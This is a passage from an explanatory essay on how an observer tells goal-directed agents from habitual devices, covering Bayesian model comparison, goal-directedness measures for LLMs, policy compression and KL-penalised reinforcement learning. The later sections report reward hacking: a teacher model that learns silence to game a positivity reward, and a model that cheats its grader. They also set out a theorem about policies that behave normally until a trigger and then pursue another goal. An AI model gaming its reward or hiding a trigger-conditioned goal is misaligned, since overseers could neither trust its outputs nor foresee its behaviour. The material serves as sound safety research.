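where M is the probability that a set of hypotheses gave to the observed actions, averaged over the set.

The test system is a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device hypothesis is a rule that sets each move based on the triangle's last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. There are 24 such contexts, so there are more than 10^14 possible rules. Under an agent hypothesis, the triangle's goal is one of the balloons. It plans using the map and takes a best move except when it slips, and the observer treats all slip rates as equally likely.

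The calculation is short enough to do by hand in simple cases. Suppose the triangle circles in open space for 24 moves, encountering each of four contexts six times and always responding to a given context in the same way. Under the device hypotheses, six identical responses to one context have a probability of 1/84, so their negative log probability is −ln(1/84), or 4.43 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The total for all four contexts is 17.7 nats, compared with 33.3 for 24 random moves.

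Suppose the triangle reaches a balloon in 30 moves, each of which was the only best one. Under the agent hypothesis for that balloon, the probability of these moves is 1/31. Dividing by the four possible goals gives 1/124, which is a negative log probability of 4.8 nats. If three of the 30 moves were wrong, the negative log probability would rise to about 16.4 nats.

The table shows the costs that Orseau and colleagues report, in nats. The lower cost belongs to the better description.

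| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, which was 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Headed for one balloon, then changed to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

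In the second row, the difference of 6.85 nats makes the agent description about 940 times as probable as the device description. The third row shows that an agent can be quite clumsy and still look like an agent. The result in the fifth row depends on letting the agent change its goal occasionally. If it has to keep one goal throughout, the agent description takes 92.14 nats and the device description is more probable. For the random walk, the device description has a probability of 92 per cent, but neither description is useful, since guessing each move at random would take only 138.6 nats.

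These verdicts depend on which hypotheses the observer includes. None of the four goals was about walls, for example, so the observer could not consider that the triangle in the fourth row might want to avoid them. And a device that could sense the direction of the magenta balloon might have needed only one short rule to go straight to it.

Orseau and colleagues also consider allowing every computable device. The two descriptions then differ by at most a fixed number of bits, as the policy prior and the goal-belief prior do. If the observer penalises slow devices but not slow planning, almost everything may look like an agent, so they suggest doubling the penalty on a goal's length.

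### What the mixture predicts on a new morning

The same weights can predict the next action. Suppose Ruth's two years of ordinary mornings have left the observer 90 per cent confident in the device description. On the morning of the closure she could walk to the station, take the bus, take a taxi or stay at home. If the device hypotheses treat the notice as a new context, they give each option 25 per cent. If the agent hypotheses give the bus 91 per cent and each of the others 3, the mixture gives the bus

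0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.316

and each of the others 0.228. The bus comes out ahead even though the agent description has only a tenth of the weight, because the device description doesn't favour any option. If Ruth takes the bus, the probability that she is an agent rises from 10 to 29 per cent.

If the device hypotheses leave out notices and give the station a probability of 91 per cent, the prediction is very different, with the mixture giving the station 82 per cent. If Ruth takes the bus, the observer will have made a bad prediction, but the probability of the agent description rises to 77 per cent. A mixture therefore helps most when the habits it includes are not assumed to apply to the new case. Otherwise it may make one bad prediction before it gives goals enough weight.

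### Measures of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues compare the agent description with random guessing rather than a device in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). In their main example, a mouse has cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. They model the mouse as a planner that makes mistakes, and tune the error rate to predict its moves as well as possible. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then −0.50, against −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

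A high score doesn't show that goals predict a system better than habits do. An agent that always heads for the top right of an open room scores highly for the goal of reaching that corner, although a short rule predicts it equally well. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, because the measure doesn't depend on whether a system does well or badly by a utility function.

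The measure must exclude policy-copying utility functions, because any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for those. MacDermott and colleagues exclude them by letting utility depend only on states of the world. They mention a penalty on complex utility functions as an alternative, which would bring the measure closer to the goal-belief prior. They also warn that the measure covers only situations the system normally meets. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference takes them to different parts of the world. They suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, as moving the cheese did for the maze agents.

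Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate trying from ability:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, and the model's skill at measuring blocks should let it average 17 cm. If its towers average 16.5 cm, it has achieved 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm gain over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 75 per cent.

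In the spring of 2025, the researchers tested eight models, all since overtaken by newer ones. Most didn't make full use of their abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task, and most then built worse towers than they could have. An observer who knew their goal and their skills would therefore have expected them to be more careful than they were. But the score doesn't show what the models will do instead of pursuing the goal.

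*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, had to reach a marked square on a grid. Rotating or mirroring the grid made no significant difference to its performance, which is evidence against a simple habit such as heading right. When a door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The best short description of this model combines the goal it was given with a tendency to move towards keys.

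Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that none of this measures an objective property, and that such scores show only how well a formal model fits a system. For example, if there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse that wanders at random is as good at getting cheese as any other mouse. An observer who only wants predictions can accept this, since they are looking for a well-fitting model. Their other objection is harder to set aside. It is the familiar problem that the same behaviour fits several goals, such as getting this piece of cheese, any cheese or any food.

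### Departing from a default at a cost

The measures so far keep habits and goals in separate hypotheses, but GPT-OSS-20B seems to have had something of both at once. A single formula can represent this. Start with a default policy, the agent's habitual distribution over actions, and assume that departing from it costs effort:

P(action) ∝ default probability × exp(value / cost)

Suppose an agent by default takes its habitual action 90 per cent of the time and an alternative 10 per cent, and the alternative is now worth 2 units more. If we set the habitual action's value to zero, its weight is 0.9 whatever the penalty for departing from the default.

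| Cost | Weight of the alternative | Probability of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 × exp(1) = 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.1 × exp(2) = 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 × exp(4) = 5.46 | 0.86 |

The agent follows its default policy when the penalty for departing from it is very high, and nearly always takes the best action when the penalty is close to zero. Policy and goal descriptions are therefore the two ends of one scale. If the default policy makes all actions equally likely, the formula reduces to the error-prone planner that Baker and colleagues used to model how people interpret one another's movements.

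The formula is the best an agent can do if it tries to maximise

expected value − cost × KL(policy, default)

The KL divergence is the average of ln(policy probability / default probability) over the actions the agent takes. With a penalty of 1 per unit of divergence, keeping to the default earns 0.2. Always taking the alternative earns 2 but incurs a penalty of ln 10, or 2.30, for a net result of −0.30. Taking it 45 per cent of the time earns 0.90 and incurs a penalty of 0.41, for a net result of 0.49, the highest of any mixture.

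For Ruth, taking the bus had an expected utility of 9.2 and waiting at the station 4.0. Suppose these are her only two options and her default probability of taking the bus is 1 per cent. After an evening of planning, her cost might be 0.5, and the formula then puts the probability that she takes the bus at 99.7 per cent. If she oversleeps and rushes out, her cost might be 2, and the probability is 12 per cent. Her goals and beliefs are the same in both cases, so the formula can make predictions for the morning that was hardest to predict from either description alone.

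But the observer now also has to guess the cost and the default. If Ruth goes to the station, the observer can explain it by a high cost, and if she takes the bus, by a low one. The formula therefore predicts her choice only if the observer estimates the cost from other choices she made under similar pressure. The default also needs a short description, because one that listed all her actions would fit them without explaining them. And it must give new actions some probability, since the formula never predicts an action with a default probability of zero.

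### How people simplify their policies

Psychologists use a version of this formula in a theory called policy compression. It holds that people have a limited capacity for making their actions depend on the situation, so they give up some reward for a simpler policy. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* states the rule as

P(a | s) ∝ exp[βQ(s, a) + log P(a)]

Here Q is the average reward for action a in situation s, β is one divided by the cost, and P(a) is how often the person takes a across all situations. The default is therefore the person's average behaviour, which changes with the policy.

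This feedback can make a common action much more common. Suppose a person sees one of three equally frequent lights. The left button earns one point for two of them, and the right button earns one point for the third. At a cost of 1, the formula predicts that the person ends up pressing left 86 per cent of the time overall. The person presses the correct button 94 per cent of the time for the first two lights, but only 31 per cent of the time for the third. An observer who assumed that mistakes were equally likely for every light would predict the person's choices badly for the third.

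In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman (2024) looked for this pattern in people across a set of tasks. Participants favoured actions they took often overall, and so ignored some of the information about the situation. This bias was stronger when the best actions overlapped across situations, as they do for the first two lights. It was also stronger when people had more to remember, as expected if memory load uses up capacity that a detailed policy needs.

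*Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* cites earlier evidence that more complex policies take longer to carry out, and predicts that tighter deadlines will make people's policies simpler and less rewarding. This makes the 2021 claim's condition about time to think more exact. With less time, the penalty for complexity rises and the default policy explains more of what people do.

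However, this theory measures simplicity differently from the policy prior. Policy complexity is the average of log(P(a | s) / P(a)), which measures how much the action depends on the situation. Suppose a person learns an arbitrary button for each of a thousand pictures, left for half and right for half. This policy has a complexity of one bit. So does pressing left for animals and right for plants, if half the pictures show animals. Yet the first policy takes about a thousand bits to describe, and the second takes very few. Lai and Gershman's results therefore support a preference for policies that ignore details of the situation, which is only part of what the policy prior assumes.

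### Whether Occam's razor applies to actions

If agents do tend to have simple policies, they may have a good reason to. A post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, raised the question of whether Occam's razor has an instrumental version, a principle of preferring simple policies just as the ordinary razor is a principle of preferring simple hypotheses.

The post gives a reason to doubt it. Probabilities have to add up to one, so only a limited number of hypotheses can have short codes, and a forecaster has to save those codes for the most likely ones. Expected utility has no such limit, because finding that one option is better than expected doesn't make the others worse. An ideal decision-maker also has no reason to prefer a policy that is a simple rule over one that is a huge table if both lead to the same actions.

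According to the most practical reply in the discussion, real agents have to estimate how good their policies are. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 equally good policies and picks the one with the best results. Luck alone will make that policy look about 3.2 standard errors better than it is, compared with about 1.5 if the agent tries only 10. There are far more complicated policies than simple ones, so an agent with little experience should require better results from a complicated policy before choosing it. This preference for simplicity matters less as the agent gains experience. It is some reason to expect simpler policies from beginners than from experts, but not from highly capable agents in familiar surroundings.

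Another reply was that an agent can choose actions by inference. It treats its own future actions as uncertain and asks what it probably did, given that things went well. The instrumental razor then becomes a case of the ordinary one. If the probability of things going well is proportional to exp(value / cost), this reasoning gives the default-policy formula, with the default as the prior. Replacing the default with the policy prior gives

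P(policy) ∝ 2^(−K(policy)) × exp(value / cost)

This formula is one way to express the closer combination from 2021. The agent's goals and world-model determine the value, and the first factor favours short policies. Suppose adding "take the number 12 when the line is closed" makes Ruth's policy ten bits longer, and the exception is worth 5.2 units each time she uses it. With the cost parameter set to 1, she has a 15 per cent chance of adopting it for a single closure and 97 per cent if the line will be closed for two days. An observer using this formula expects an agent to keep its habits through rare and minor inconveniences and to revise them when a problem lasts.

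### Why a small departure can change behaviour completely

Developers use the same formula when they train language models by reinforcement learning. The default is the model's policy before this training, which it often learned by imitating people. A KL penalty discourages departures from that policy. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image-generating models, gives the best policy under such a penalty as the original policy multiplied by exp(reward / β), where β is the strength of the penalty.

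Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that a small KL divergence from a model that imitates people does not ensure that a capable agent behaves like those people. A good imitator can't be certain what people would do in a new situation, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take. The agent can build its policy from those actions and still keep the divergence small.

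Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator with a simplicity prior over computer programs. Take any program that describes the people in the training data, and modify it so that it behaves identically until some unprecedented event E occurs, and from then on pursues a utility function U almost perfectly. The modified program is longer by

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × past) + d

bits. Here v is the level of utility the program aims for, "past" is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a constant that covers the planner. Until E happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of training data can count against the modified one. The imitator must leave it at least 2^(−Δ) of the weight of the original, and an agent that switches to this policy when E occurs pays at most about Δ bits in total, however long it goes on.

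More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and this happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They also ran an experiment in which a language model played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An unmodified copy of the same model, Mixtral, played the student and also served as the default. The teacher had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation. With the larger budget, it learned to say nothing, even when the student wrote something like an apology for bothering the teacher. The student then also fell silent, and the reward model gave silence a neutral score of 0.5. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent less consistently.

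The teacher used most of its budget on the first few empty replies. After that, the default also predicted silence, so continuing used almost none. The default-policy formula gives the same result if an observer applies it to whole conversations. Starting a pattern with a default probability of 1 in 22,000 uses 10 nats. If the pattern earns 20 more units of reward than normal conversation and the penalty is 1 unit per nat, it becomes about 22,000 times as probable as normal conversation. Observers should therefore look at the total departure a model is allowed. Even an average of only 0.04 nats a token adds up to the smaller of the two budgets over 256 tokens.

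The experiment showed that training can amplify a simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show, but it didn't test the theory's claim that near-optimal policies are simple in general. Real language models are far from the ideal imitator in the theorem. Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any well-supported hypothesis. The leftover probability is the chance that it asks a person for help. In theory, staying close to this imitator also keeps an agent close to the people it learned from, but nobody has an efficient way to build one.

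Later work suggests that a strong enough penalty can hold a model back, but that it also prevents useful changes. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained a model whose grader it could cheat. Without a penalty, the model cheated in up to 49.8 per cent of cases. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but mostly by limiting useful changes as well, and the model's accuracy stayed within three points of where it started. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) changed the reward instead. The penalty made training work much better with an ordinary reward model, but worse with one designed not to overrate unfamiliar answers.

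Cohen and colleagues' result gives an observer reason to weigh goals more heavily in new situations, even if the agent has kept close to its default so far. The default matters most where it strongly favours one action, as it does for Ruth on an ordinary Tuesday. Where it spreads its probability over many actions, a modest difference in value can decide what the agent does. The observer also needs to know whether the developers used a penalty, since *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training leaves it out. Without the penalty, the model's earlier habits may be a poor guide to its behaviour after training, even in familiar situations.
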